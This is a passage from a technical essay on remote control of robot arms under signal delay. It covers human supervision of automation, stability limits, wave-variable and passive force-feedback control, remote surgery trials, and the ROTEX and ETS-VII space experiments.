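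Watching is also hard. Bainbridge cited studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could keep their visual attention on a display for at most about half an hour when little happened on it. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control.

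Bainbridge's most difficult point is that if designers use a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, nobody can check each decision as it happens. This leaves the operator with what she called "an impossible task", judging only whether the results seem acceptable, without the abilities that made the computer worth installing.

Experiments support part of the argument. In one, researchers had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to make or recommend decisions, and then made the system fail. Low awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and the amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept.

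*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment in which thirty people worked with a computer on a simulated control task, dividing up four functions: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Automating only the last function improved performance most while the automation worked, but when it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions recovered worse. Automating the selection of options lowered workload and was associated with better situation awareness, but improved performance only slightly. When person and computer generated options together, they did worse than either did alone.

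Awareness does not simply fall as automation rises, and a compromise between person and computer can be worse than either extreme. The harm from taking people out of the action appeared when something failed, as Bainbridge would have predicted. Neither experiment can show how much skill people lose over years of watching. The argument for such a loss relies more on her reasoning and on general evidence about unused skills.

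### Replies to the objection

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that was not feasible, practise on a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated, so training has to teach general ways of solving problems. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice with real faults.

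She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. If people have to follow a computer's decisions in detail, she thought the computer should use methods and a speed that they can follow, even if that is less efficient. This is easier for a remote arm than for a power station, because an operator can check a short sequence such as "lower, touch, lift, step right" against a few still pictures.

Bainbridge's simplest remedy is to shut the process down automatically when that is easy and cheap, which would suit many remote machines. An arm holding a block can usually stop and stay where it is while its operator spends half an hour working out what happened, but an aircraft or a machine drifting towards something cannot. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she thought that only a reliable automatic response would do, and that nobody should build the process if such a response was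 impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

Delay also changes the alternatives to supervision. In a process plant, the alternative to a bored supervisor may be a skilled operator working the controls by hand. With a delay of 20 minutes, even a well-trained operator on Earth cannot work this way or take over quickly. The objection is then a reason to give the machine better ways of stopping safely and to keep its supervisors good at diagnosis. It has more force at delays of a second or two, where people can still work by hand and might reasonably do so to stay in practice.

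The supervisors that Ferrell and Sheridan had in mind were also busy. With all three routines and the longest delay, McCandlish's two operators still gave a command every 10 to 17 seconds on average. According to the waiting formula, a designer should keep enlarging commands to save time, but each enlargement also leaves the supervisor with less to do and less recent knowledge of the machine.

The scales of automation describe designs but do not show which one to choose, so they do not settle how large the commands should be. The engineer David Kaber questioned whether they were useful for design at all. Other critics dislike the single line from manual to automatic because it suggests that more automation always means less human control. SRI's nut program is a fair counterexample. The arm did far more by itself, yet the operator still chose the nut and the container, and could stop the program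 by giving any new instruction.

In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defended the approach he had helped develop, arguing that simplifying the model in some places and elaborating it in others could meet some of Kaber's concerns. In the model, a higher degree of automation improves routine performance and lowers workload but makes people worse at coping when the automation fails. This trade-off is more useful to a designer than a level number because it shows what to measure. McCandlish and SRI measured how long the job took when the routines worked, but not how well an operator could finish it after a routine had failed halfway, which is the more worrying case when the link has a delay.

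## Keeping direct control under delay

Supervisory control suits jobs that people can break into steps in advance. Surgery and work done largely by feel can rarely be planned this way. For these jobs, some engineers kept the operator steering by hand and looked for ways to make the control loop tolerate the delay.

### The limit on quick corrections

Suppose that an operator sets the speed of an arm in proportion to the distance it still has to go. Without a delay, the arm slows down as it gets close and stops on the target. With a delay, its speed depends on where it was one round trip ago:

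x′(t) = −k·x(t − T)

- x is the arm's distance from the target, and x′ is the rate at which that distance changes.
- T is the round-trip delay.
- k is the gain, which sets how strongly the operator reacts. If k is 0.5 per second, an error of 10 centimetres produces a speed of 5 centimetres a second.

Whether the arm settles depends only on k multiplied by T. Suppose it starts 10 centimetres from the target and kT is 1. Throughout the first delay the operator sees an error of 10 centimetres, and in that time the arm reaches the target. The picture has only just begun to show the arm moving, so the arm overshoots by 5 centimetres before it turns back. The later swings get smaller. If kT is 2, the arm overshoots by 15 centimetres, and the swings grow.

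At the border between these cases, the arm keeps swinging by the same amount forever. If that swing is x(t) = cos(ωt), where ω sets how quickly it repeats, the left side of the equation becomes −ω·sin(ωt) and the right side becomes −k·cos(ωt − ωT). Delaying a cosine by a quarter of a cycle turns it into a sine, so the two sides have the same shape when ωT = π/2 and the same size when ω = k, which gives kT = π/2, or about 1.57. With no delay the error always dies away, and as kT rises from zero, this is the first point at which a steady swing is possible. The loop is therefore stable only if kT is below π/2.

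A loop just under the limit swings many times before it settles. It reaches the target without overshooting only if kT is no more than 1/e, or about 0.37.

| Round-trip delay | Highest stable k | Speed this gives for a 10 cm error | Highest k without overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 15.7 per second | 157 cm/s | 3.7 per second |
| 3 s | 0.52 per second | 5.2 cm/s | 0.12 per second |
| 1,200 s | 0.0013 per second | 0.13 mm/s | 0.0003 per second |

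Keeping direct control stable under delay means moving slowly. With a 20-minute delay, an operator who wanted no overshoot would have to start at 0.03 millimetres a second and slow down from there.

Designers can also build the slowness into the equipment. *Performance constraints and compensation for teleoperation with delay* treats the delay as a limit on bandwidth, or how fast a loop can respond, and interprets filtering feedback signals as a way to stay within that limit. It also proposes a hand controller that resists the operator's inputs, so the operator cannot steer too fast for the delay.

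The equation is a simplification. Real arms have inertia and motors that take time to respond, which usually lowers the limit, but operators can help offset this by anticipating. They can also avoid the limit by making a move and then waiting to see the result. Still, the equation describes continuous steering well enough to show why a delay of a tenth of a second is a nuisance, while a delay of several seconds is a different kind of problem.

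### How a delayed link adds energy

Force feedback makes whatever the follower touches part of the control loop. Niemeyer and colleagues describe two basic arrangements. In the first, the leader sends its position to the follower, and a sensor at the follower's tip sends back the contact force. The operator feels only the contact, but a tiny movement against a stiff surface produces a large force, so the gain can be very high. In the second, each arm tries to match the other's position, as if a spring and a damper joined their tips. This arrangement is more stable, but the operator also feels the follower's weight and friction.

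Delay can destabilize both, and the easiest way to see why is to count energy. One example is a link that sends the leader's speed out and the follower's contact force back, with a delay of one second each way. The operator pushes the leader forward 10 centimetres in one second, then holds it still. A second later the follower makes the same movement, dragging a box that resists with a force of 10 newtons, and does one joule of work on it. The force reaches the operator after another second, when the leader is no longer moving.

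The operator felt the force only after the movement had ended, and so did no work. Without the delay, the operator would have felt the 10 newtons while moving and supplied the joule. Instead, the follower's power supply provides it, and the control scheme does not account for it. A box dragged over a floor turns this energy into heat, but a springy surface returns it by pushing the follower away, so the next swing can start with more energy than the last.

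A passive system can never give out more energy than it stored at the start plus what it has received since. Walls, blocks and springs are passive. If two passive systems are in contact, the combination is also passive, and the contact is stable. A designer who does not know what the arm will touch therefore only has to make the arms and the link passive. People can add energy with their muscles, but according to Niemeyer and colleagues they seem to manage stable contact with anything passive. The guarantee does not cover surroundings that move by themselves, such as a running machine or a beating heart.

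Lee and Spong (2005) argue in *Passive Bilateral Control of Teleoperators under Constant Time-Delay* that passivity also improves safety, because a passive system can supply only a limited amount of energy, which limits the damage it can do.

### Sending waves

Sheridan reported that delayed force feedback had failed in theory and in experiment, but this applied to the simple arrangement, in which the link transmits speed and force unmodified. Anderson and Spong (1989), in *Bilateral control of teleoperators with time delay*, used passivity to explain why existing systems became unstable in some environments. Their remedy came from scattering theory, which describes how waves travel along something like an electrical cable and reflect from its end. Such waves gain no energy in transit, however long the delay. Anderson and Spong claimed stability for any environment and any delay, though they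 had only preliminary results from a single-axis hand controller.

Niemeyer and Slotine's *Stable Adaptive Teleoperation* (1991) extended the result and put it in an equivalent form that is easier to work with. The computer at each end combines speed and force into two new quantities, called wave variables:

u = (b·x′ + F) / √(2b)

v = (b·x′ − F) / √(2b)

- x′ is the speed and F the force at that end of the link.
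- u is the wave that travels from the leader to the follower.
- v is the wave that travels back.
- b is the wave impedance, a number the designer chooses, which converts a speed into a force.

Squaring both and subtracting makes most of the terms cancel. What remains is u² − v² = 2·x′·F, and since speed times force is power,

power = ½u² − ½v²

For example, if b is 10 newton-seconds per metre and the operator pushes with 3 newtons at 0.2 metres a second, then u is about 1.12 and v is about −0.22. The outgoing wave carries 0.625 watts and the returning wave carries 0.025 watts. The difference is the 0.6 watts the operator supplies.

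This separation keeps the link passive despite the delay. When a link carries speed and force, the power at each end is the product of the two, and the delay pairs the speed from one moment with the force from another. Each wave carries its own power, which is a square and so can't be negative. A wave that arrives late still delivers only the energy that went into it. Lozano, Chopra and Spong prove this in *Passivation of Force Reflecting Bilateral Teleoperators with Time Varying Delay* by showing that the energy that has gone into the link, minus the energy that has come out, equals the energy of the waves still in transit, which can't be negative however long the delay is.

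In the example of the operator and the box, with b at 10, v is zero until the first wave comes back, so the operator feels a force of b times the speed, or 1 newton. Over 10 centimetres, the operator puts in 0.1 joules. When the wave arrives, it makes the stationary follower push with 2 newtons. The box needs 10 newtons to move, so it stays still, and the wave bounces back, pushing the operator with 2 newtons and returning the 0.1 joules. To move the box, the operator has to keep pushing until enough force builds up. The follower can no longer do a joule of work unless someone supplies that energy.

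A wave that reflects back and forth between the two ends disturbs the operator's hand each time it returns. Designers reduce these reflections by matching the controllers at each end to the wave impedance b.

### When the delay changes

The basic proof assumes a constant delay, which is a poor assumption for the internet. If the delay grows by 0.2 seconds every second, a wave sent over one second is received over 1.25 seconds. Its height is the same, so it delivers 25 per cent more energy than the sender put in. A shrinking delay is harmless because it compresses the wave.

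Lozano and colleagues scaled down the arriving wave to remove the extra energy that a growing delay adds. If the delay grows at a rate r, multiplying the wave by √(1 − r) removes exactly that energy; for r = 0.2, the factor is about 0.89. In their simulation, a system designed for a constant delay became unstable when the delay kept growing, even though the follower was moving freely. With the correction, the follower's speed stayed within bounds, as did the forces when it pressed on a rigid wall.

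The designer needs to know how fast the delay might grow, but always allowing for the worst case makes the system sluggish. Passivity alone did not guarantee good performance, so Lozano and colleagues also had to limit the follower's speed to the leader's range before the follower tracked the leader well.

Later methods track energy directly. Niemeyer and colleagues describe one in which the controller at each end has an energy budget and may apply a force only if the budget can cover the work. To send energy across the link, a controller first subtracts it from its own budget, and the other controller adds it when the message arrives. A delayed message therefore cannot create energy, and a lost one only removes some. The controllers can use whatever rules give the operator the best feel and intervene only when the budget runs low.

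### More damping for more delay

Wave variables have a practical drawback. They carry speed, so nothing in the basic scheme directly corrects a gap between the two arms' positions, and small errors can add up to a drift. Many systems therefore use the simpler arrangement in which a virtual spring and damper connect the arms, with extra damping at each end to absorb energy. Engineers knew from experience that this worked if the damping was large and the delay small. A later proof, which Niemeyer and colleagues cite, gives the condition for passivity with a constant delay:

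Bd > K(τ₁ + τ₂) / 2

- Bd is the extra damping at each arm, in newtons per metre-per-second of speed.
- K is the stiffness of the virtual spring.
- τ₁ and τ₂ are the delays in the two directions, so their sum is the round trip. (Niemeyer and colleagues call half the sum the round-trip delay, which appears to be a slip.)

The condition makes sense if one imagines the arms swinging in opposite directions. The spring pulls the leader towards where the follower was τ₁ seconds ago. Compared with a spring that acts instantly, this adds a force of about K times τ₁ times the speed, in the direction the leader is already moving. The follower experiences the same effect, with τ₂ in place of τ₁. Together, these extra forces add energy in proportion to K(τ₁ + τ₂). The two dampers remove energy in proportion to 2Bd, and they must remove more than the extra forces add.

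A stiffness of 200 newtons per metre is fairly soft, since pushing 1 centimetre into a wall gives a force of 2 newtons. With a round-trip delay of 0.1 seconds, this stiffness needs damping of 10 newton-seconds per metre. An operator moving the leader at 10 centimetres a second then feels 1 newton of drag from its damper, which is noticeable but bearable. With a round trip of 7 seconds, about the delay in a force-feedback test with an arm in orbit, the damping has to be 700 newton-seconds per metre, and the same movement meets 70 newtons of drag, roughly the weight of a 7-kilogram load.

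The designer can keep the damping at 10 and soften the spring instead. With a 7-second delay, the stiffness must stay below 2.9 newtons per metre, and an operator who pushed 10 centimetres into a wall would feel less than a third of a newton.

Lee and Spong proved that a related controller is passive without using wave variables, and theirs also brings the arms' positions together when nothing is pushing on them. Its standard setting requires twice as much damping for a given stiffness and delay, because each arm also reacts to its own delayed position. In a simulation with a delay of two seconds each way, an operator pressed the follower against a wall and withdrew it without instability, and felt the wall through the spring. But the heavy damping made the force jump when the operator started to move. Less damping would have reduced the jump but required a softer spring, which would have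 made the wall feel fainter. Lee and Spong describe this as a trade-off between agility and force reflection.

### What the operator feels

Dale Lawrence analysed this kind of distortion in *Stability and Transparency in Bilateral Teleoperation* (1993). Transparency is the degree to which a system makes the remote object feel as it would in the hand, with the same relation between force and movement. Lawrence's general design sends force and speed in both directions, so the follower can start to move as soon as the operator pushes, even before the leader has moved.

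The wave equations show how a delay spoils transparency. For slow movements, a rigid wall at the far end feels like a spring with a stiffness of b/T, and free space feels like a mass of b·T, where T is now the delay in one direction. These are the values with b at 10, leaving out the arms themselves:

| One-way delay | A rigid wall feels like | Free space feels like |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | a spring of 200 N/m | a mass of 0.5 kg |
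| 1 s | a spring of 10 N/m | a mass of 10 kg |
| 3.5 s | a spring of 2.9 N/m | a mass of 35 kg |

With the longest delay, empty space feels heavy to the operator and a wall offers hardly any resistance. Raising b makes the wall feel firmer but empty space feel heavier. Niemeyer and colleagues suggest lowering b when the follower is clear of obstacles and raising it just before contact, which helps only if someone can tell when contact is coming.

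The stiffnesses in the first and last rows also appeared in the damping example because wave variables link stiffness, impedance and delay by b = K·T, and the simpler controller links stiffness, damping and delay in the same way. A designer who switches methods therefore faces much the same trade-off.

Passivity is also a stricter condition than stability requires, and a system in which every part is passive often has more damping than the task needs. Nor does passivity ensure that the operator can do the task, since an arm that never moves is also passive. At a delay of several seconds, the guarantee mainly means that the operator can hold the leader without it thrashing about, which is useful but does not make the arm easy to work with.

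Designers can also present the force through sound or vibration, which avoids the instability in the same way as the visual display Black suggested.

### Controllers that learn

Two 2026 papers use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to raise a score, to improve performance over a delayed link. They treat guarantees very differently.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Gain Tuning in Control of Teleoperation Manipulators* (Attarzadeh, Ghaemifar and colleagues, 2026) keeps the spring-and-damper controller but uses a learned program to adjust the follower's stiffness and damping as it moves. The program may choose only values that satisfy a stability condition. When both arms use the same settings, this is the damping condition above with a small safety margin. The simulated follower had flexible joints, which tend to vibrate, and the delay in each direction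 varied up to one second. The arms settled quickly and followed each other closely.

Putting a learned program inside a proven limit is sensible, but the guarantee is weaker than it looks. Attarzadeh and colleagues argue that the program can change the settings at any speed within the limit. This is doubtful because stiffening a stretched spring adds energy, which their short proof doesn't account for. They also don't explain how they enforced the limit during training. The only restriction they describe for the network's output keeps the settings positive. The simulated follower moved through empty space, so the test did not include contact, where force feedback is most likely to go wrong.

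In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teleoperation under Stochastic Delays*, Deng and Yang (2026) tried to compensate for the delay by predicting the leader's movement. A neural network with a memory of recent positions estimates where the leader is now. A conventional controller drives the follower towards that estimate, and a second learned program adds small corrections to the motor forces. They trained everything in simulation and then ran it on a real arm without retraining.

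With a delay that varied randomly from 90 to 290 milliseconds, the average gap between the arms was 3.7 centimetres in simulation and 4.5 on the real robot. In simulation, an earlier learning method averaged 10 centimetres, and a conventional controller without prediction swung so wildly that its error reached 1.35 metres. The test on real hardware makes this large improvement more convincing.

But no person was steering the leader. It followed a smooth, preset curve, and the training had used randomly varied figures of eight, so its movements were unusually easy to predict. If an operator's hand moving at 20 centimetres a second stops dead, the follower can't respond for up to 0.29 seconds and may travel nearly 6 centimetres further, because prediction can't account for a decision the operator hasn't yet made. Deng and Yang offer no proof of stability, and their system doesn't return force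 to the operator.

### Surgery at a distance

Surgeons have kept direct control mainly by keeping the delay short. On 7 September 2001, Jacques Marescaux and his team in New York removed the gallbladder of a woman in Strasbourg, using a ZEUS surgical robot and a high-speed fibre-optic line. The procedure became known as Operation Lindbergh. The robot returned no force to the surgeons' hands, so they relied on the picture.

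*Optimal Motion Scaling for Delayed Telesurgery* (Lim, Richter and colleagues, 2025) reports an average round-trip delay of 155 milliseconds over about 14,000 kilometres. That distance must be for the round trip, because the cities are only about 6,200 kilometres apart. Light in a glass fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, so travel took about 70 milliseconds, and equipment accounted for the rest. In the simple model at the start of this section, this delay allows k to reach about 2.4 per second without overshoot, which is fast enough for careful work.

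The dedicated line was too expensive for general use. From 2003, surgeons at a hospital in Hamilton, Ontario, used a commercial network to operate on patients 400 kilometres away in North Bay. They completed dozens of procedures over the next few years, with a typical round-trip delay of 135 to 150 milliseconds.

There is no agreed limit for a safe delay. Lim and colleagues cite the surgeon Mehran Anvari, who found that surgeons adapted to 150 milliseconds with little effort but had to slow down deliberately beyond 175 to 200. Another group, which tested remote surgery on animals over a distance of 3,000 kilometres, found that it became markedly harder above 270 milliseconds and suggested 320 as a practical maximum. Some studies report worse performance at delays as short as 50 milliseconds. These differences are understandable, since "impaired" can mean a measurable loss of precision or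 an operation that a surgeon would refuse to continue.

### Smaller movements

Motion scaling is a simple way to tolerate a little more delay. The instrument moves only a fraction of the distance the surgeon's hand moves, so at a scale of 0.2, a 5-centimetre hand movement moves the instrument 1 centimetre. If the surgeon's hand reacts as before, this multiplies the gain k by 0.2, and the loop can tolerate five times the delay. Surgeons adjust to the scale, so the real benefit is smaller. They also need a clutch to disconnect the instrument while they reposition their hands, as one lifts a computer mouse at the edge of a desk.

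Lim and colleagues tested motion scaling with ten people who had no experience of remote surgery, using a mouse to hit targets on a screen. Delays ranged up to 750 milliseconds and scales from 0.1 to 1. With a delay, scales of 0.4 and below reduced errors. The smallest scales also made people slower, except at 750 milliseconds, where they lost so much time to overshooting that smaller movements did not slow them significantly. The best scale generally fell as the delay rose, but it differed from person to person. In a test on a surgical robot at delays of 200 and 500 milliseconds, smaller scales also slowed the work but made the forces gentler.

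Fitting the scale to each person seems to add only a little. Jiang and Chua (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Context-dependent Personalized Movement Compensation in Delayed Telemanipulation*, measured how far twenty people overshot at delays of 100, 250 and 400 milliseconds, and calculated a scale for each person, delay, distance and direction. Scaling improved some important measures by up to 20 to 25 per cent, most clearly at the longer delays, but it worked less well on the real robot than in simulation. Personal scales were more accurate than a shared one mainly for short inward movements at a moderate delay. People always did the unassisted trials first, so practice may explain part of the improvement over no scaling, but it doesn't explain the differences between personal and shared scales, because Jiang and Chua varied the order of those trials.

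### Evidence from patients

Until recently, the clinical evidence consisted of individual cases and small series from specialized centres. *Feasibility and Initial Outcomes of Telesurgery in Urology*, a review of operations on the urinary and male reproductive organs, found no randomized trials. The Chinese series it covers include one of 29 kidney operations, with a total delay of about 176 milliseconds, and one of six operations between Beijing and Sanya, 3,000 kilometres apart, with a total delay of about 171 milliseconds. *Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China* (Tai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) then reported a trial at several hospitals, but it had no comparison group. Such studies can show that remote surgery is feasible, but not whether the patients would have done better with a surgeon in the room.

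The best evidence so far comes from *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*, a trial by Ye Wang of the Chinese PLA General Hospital and colleagues, published in The BMJ in January 2026. Five hospitals in China enrolled 72 patients who needed their prostate or part of a kidney removed. The researchers randomly assigned them to remote or local robotic surgery. They aimed to show that remote surgery was not much worse, and decided in advance to accept a success rate up to 10 percentage points lower.

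Remote surgery performed comparably to in-person surgery in a trial. ReachMD's *Telesurgery vs. Robotic Surgery* (2026) reports a difference of 0.02 in the probability of success, with similar complications and early recovery. The surgeons operated from 1,000 to 2,800 kilometres away, according to The Star's *Remote surgery comparable to in-person for these procedures* (2026), which also quotes the researchers' claim that this was the first randomized trial of remote surgery.

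The result is encouraging but based on few patients. After withdrawals, 32 patients had remote surgery and 31 had local surgery, according to *First Randomized Trial Finds Telesurgery Matches Local Robotic Outcomes Over Long Distances*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. Even if all 32 remote operations had succeeded, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 9 per cent. The surgeons had each done more than 500 robotic operations, so the result may not apply to less experienced surgeons. ReachMD notes that the trial did not assess long-term cancer outcomes, cost or training. *Telesurgery in prostate cancer*, a review of the field, lists cost among the main obstacles to wider use, along with regulation, ethics and logistics.

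The trial also provides little evidence of how well surgeons cope with a delay, because the delay was so short. Particle.news reports a round trip of 20.1 to 47.5 milliseconds. This is probably the network delay alone, since the researchers measured the display delay separately, so it isn't directly comparable with the totals of about 170 milliseconds in the earlier Chinese series. Still, the network added less than the 50 milliseconds at which an effect first appears in the most cautious studies.

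Direct control may still be possible over fibre between opposite sides of the world. The route would be at least 20,000 kilometres long, and a signal would take about 200 milliseconds to make the round trip. That leaves 120 milliseconds for cameras, computers and switches before the total delay reaches the suggested maximum of 320 milliseconds. Travel time alone exceeds that maximum on a link through a geostationary relay.

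## Robot arms in orbit

Operators on the ground usually reach an arm in low Earth orbit through such a relay. In the 1990s, the round trip took 5 to 7 seconds, and operators cannot make up for that much delay by making smaller hand movements. Two experiments of that decade dealt with the delay in opposite ways. ROTEX, a German robot that flew on the Space Shuttle in 1993, let the operator steer a simulation while sensors on the real arm corrected the simulation's errors. On the Japanese satellite ETS-VII, in 1999, operators felt the real contact force in their hands about seven seconds late.

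### ROTEX

DLR's *ROTEX (1988–1993)* describes a small six-joint arm mounted in a rack inside Spacelab, the laboratory that the Shuttle Columbia carried into orbit. Its tasks were to assemble a small lattice structure, unplug and reconnect a replaceable unit with a twist-lock connector, and catch a floating object. Its gripper held sixteen sensors, including nine laser range finders, touch sensors, two force sensors and a pair of tiny cameras. Gerd Hirzinger, who led the DLR group, wrote with Brunner and colleagues in *Preparing a New Generation of Space Robots* that it was probably the most complex gripper anyone had built.

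The arm worked in four ways. It could run a program prepared on the ground, or an astronaut on board could steer it while watching a stereo television picture. An operator on the ground could steer it with the help of a simulation, or could rehearse a whole task in the simulation and then send the rehearsed task up to the arm. To steer from the ground, the operator pushed and twisted a ball that sensed movement in all six directions but returned no force. Force feedback was not feasible with a round-trip delay of 6 to 7 seconds, according to Niemeyer and colleagues.

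### The predictive display

A predictive display simulates the distant arm and shows the operator at once how it should respond to a command. Suppose the delay is three seconds each way. The video is three seconds old, and a command given now will take three seconds to reach the arm, so the simulated arm is six seconds ahead of the video. An operator who trusts the simulation can move the arm continuously instead of waiting after each movement.

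The simulation can also let the operator and the robot work at different paces. Penin and Matsumoto describe a 1990 proposal with two such "clutches". One lets the operator hurry through the easy parts of a job and slow down for the hard ones, while the robot follows at its own speed. The other lets the operator try several approaches in the simulation and send only the best.

Some displays draw the predicted arm over the delayed video, which makes it easy to see when the model is wrong. But the drawing is hard to keep aligned from every viewpoint, and a poor match stresses the operator. Penin and Matsumoto found that most recent systems used separate screens, with the graphics for steering and the video for checking.

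A drawing of a space arm's movements can easily be inaccurate. Designers make these arms light for launch, so they bend, and their gears have some play. The joint sensors therefore only roughly indicate the tip's position. Contact is much harder to simulate than free movement because it depends on friction and stiffness as well as position.

### Rehearsing a task and sending it up

Telesensor programming was DLR's way of letting the robot handle these errors. The operator demonstrates the task in the simulation, which also calculates what each of the gripper's sensors should register. A task then goes through these steps:

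1. The operator guides the simulated gripper to the part and carries out the job, repeating and adjusting it as necessary.
2. The system records the movement relative to the part, together with the sensor readings that should accompany it.
3. The operator sends this package to the spacecraft.
4. The robot follows the movement, but uses its real sensors to correct the path as it goes.
5. The measurements come back to the ground, where they correct the model for the next task.

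Suppose the simulated range finders read 20 millimetres when the gripper is correctly positioned above a connector, but the real connector is 4 millimetres lower than in the model. The robot lowers the gripper until its real range finders also read 20 millimetres, so it corrects the error without having to send it over the link. If it only repeated the simulated positions, it would stop 24 millimetres above the connector.

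Niemeyer and colleagues describe the system as two control loops running in parallel. On the spacecraft, a controller moves the real arm, whose sensors measure the surroundings and feed back to the controller. The ground loop simulates all of these parts in the same arrangement. It leaves out the transmission delay, so it runs ahead of the real loop, and it can display quantities that nobody can measure on the real robot.

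The two loops exchange information through a shared database, the world model. Before a task, the database supplies what people already know, such as the shape and position of the connector. Afterwards, software combines the real sensor data and updates the database, so that the next rehearsal starts from the corrected position. The update takes seconds to arrive, too late to help with a movement already under way, so the arm first has to handle the error using its onboard sensors.

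The simulation has to predict the robot's own corrections as well as its free movement. Otherwise, the simulated arm would drift away from the real one every time the real one adjusted its path. Hirzinger, Brunner and colleagues (1993) report in *Sensor-based space robotics* that their simulation predicted both.

### Catching a floating object

In ROTEX's most famous test, computers on the ground, rather than on the robot, closed the control loop. *Vision-guided grasping in Space* describes the target as a metal cube, originally 2 centimetres across, with its corners cut off to leave eight bright triangles and six dark squares. On 3 May 1993, an operator moved the robot's hand until its cameras could see the object. Computers at Oberpfaffenhofen, near Munich, then analysed the pictures from orbit, calculated the object's motion and sent back commands. The delay varied, reaching more than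 six seconds.

The automatic part took about 11 seconds. With a six-second round-trip delay, feedback could reach the ground in that time only for commands sent in the first five seconds, so the ground system must have sent the rest based on its prediction.

A floating object is about the best target one could choose for this. Nothing pushes it, so it drifts at a steady speed, and a solid cube with its corners evenly cut off also spins steadily. If p is its position and v its velocity, its position after a delay T is

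p + v × T

The difficulty is measuring the velocity v accurately. An error of 1 millimetre per second grows to 6 millimetres after 6 seconds, which is a lot for an object 2 centimetres wide. The computers therefore compared each new picture with the predicted one and used the difference to improve their estimate.

The feedback loop for the catch ran through the ground station, according to the caption of DLR's own picture, although DLR presents the catch as a demonstration of local feedback loops. *Telerobotics with large time delays* (Hirzinger, Landzettel and Fagerer, 1994) also describes the object as grasped "fully automatically from ground". The catch is therefore better evidence for prediction than for onboard autonomy. If a finger had knocked the object and changed its motion, the ground station would have kept aiming at the wrong place for several seconds.

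### The Roseborough dilemma

A predictive display would be either unreliable or unnecessary, depending on how good its model of the robot and its surroundings is, a paradox that Penin and Matsumoto call the Roseborough dilemma. If the model is poor, commands that work in the simulation may fail in reality or make the robot press too hard on something. If the model is almost perfect, nobody needs to steer, because a programmer can work out the whole task in advance and let the robot run it.

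The operator's model is never perfect, but it doesn't need to be. The display gives the operator a rough idea of what is happening until the real data arrive, and the arm makes up for the remaining error by yielding when it touches something, a property engineers call compliance. For example, if a hole is one millimetre from where the model puts it, an arm with a stiffness of 50 newtons per millimetre presses against the side with 50 newtons, while an arm with a stiffness of 1 newton per millimetre presses with 1 newton and can slide into place.

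The dilemma also holds only if the operator is there just to make up for an inaccurate model. An exact model of a satellite would show where every connector is, but somebody would still have to decide which one to unplug.

In *Towards Supervising Remote Dexterous Robots Across Time Delay*, Hambuchen, Bluethmann and colleagues report some measurements of how much local control helps. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, they had Robonaut, a humanoid robot, grasp a fixed handrail of the kind astronauts hold outside a spacecraft. An operator first steered the robot using only the camera picture, with and without a two-second delay. Then the robot found and grasped the rail by itself.

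| Method | Time to finish | Time in contact | Highest force | Force added up over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, no delay | 25 s | 10 s | 117 N | 542 N·s |
| By hand, 2 s delay | 48 s | 23 s | 137 N | 1,308 N·s |
| Automatic | 35 s | 25 s | 28 N | 330 N·s |

Dividing the last column by the time in contact gives an average force of about 54 newtons by hand without the delay, 57 with it, and 13 for the automatic grasp. The delay made the operator push for longer, though not much harder, and the longer pushing is hard on the machinery. The automatic grasp was slower than the operator without a delay but 13 seconds faster than the operator with one, and it was gentler than both. This was one simple job with an object that the robot's cameras could find, so the times might be quite different for a less tidy task.

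### When the model is too wrong

Compliance can absorb a few millimetres of error, but not a missing bolt or a box that has moved across the room. A group at the University of Pennsylvania worked on how to handle these larger errors. *Model Based Teleoperation to Eliminate Feedback Delay* (Paul, Lindsay and colleagues, 1993) describes a system in which the operator moved a small robot arm connected to a simulation. When the simulated hand touched a surface, the operator felt a force immediately because it came from the model. Software turned the operator's movements into short commands, such as to move until contact, and sent them to the remote arm.

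The Pennsylvania group deliberately left out "if this happens, do that" instructions. They argued that nobody can foresee everything that might go wrong, and that every planned correction can itself go wrong. When the remote arm ran into something unexpected, it stopped and reported back. The operator's display flashed and returned to the point where the arm was stuck. The operator could then feel a replay of the movements that led to the problem before deciding what to do.

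In an early test, the operator explored the inside of a box while the remote arm followed about three seconds behind. The system could run for up to half an hour at a time. This division of work is sensible when stopping is harmless, but it would not have suited the ROTEX catch, because a floating object keeps moving. A more complicated job, cutting through a thermal blanket, later led the same group to give the remote arm more ability to react by itself.

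### Force feedback at seven seconds

None of these systems fed the delayed force back to the hand that was steering. In a survey submitted in July 1999, Penin and Matsumoto thought that direct force feedback could work only with delays of up to one or two seconds, and badly even then. That November, a team from Kyoto University and Japan's space agency, then called NASDA, tried it with a delay more than three times as long.

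Imaida, Yokokohji and colleagues (2004), in *Ground–Space Bilateral Teleoperation of ETS-VII Robot Arm by Direct Bilateral Coupling*, suspected that earlier researchers had stated the delay limit too generally. Some had used controllers that were not guaranteed to be stable with a delay, and others had used wave variables, which make the arm feel heavier as the delay grows. Imaida and colleagues instead used a virtual spring and damper, which feels sticky at long delays but adds no apparent mass.

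The satellite orbited at an altitude of 550 kilometres and carried a two-metre arm. Commands and measurements passed through a relay satellite four times a second, with a round trip of 6 to 7 seconds. The team had six periods of about 40 minutes, with roughly 30 minutes usable in each. The operator held a joystick that moved in two directions and could push back with up to about 3 newtons. Boards hid the camera pictures, so the operator had to rely on feel, a graph of the measured force, or both.

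For safety, NASDA limited the arm's tip to 2 millimetres a second. This also made the delay much easier to manage, because the tip could move no more than 14 millimetres in seven seconds. At this speed, the damper that produced 70 newtons of drag in the earlier example would produce only 1.4 newtons.

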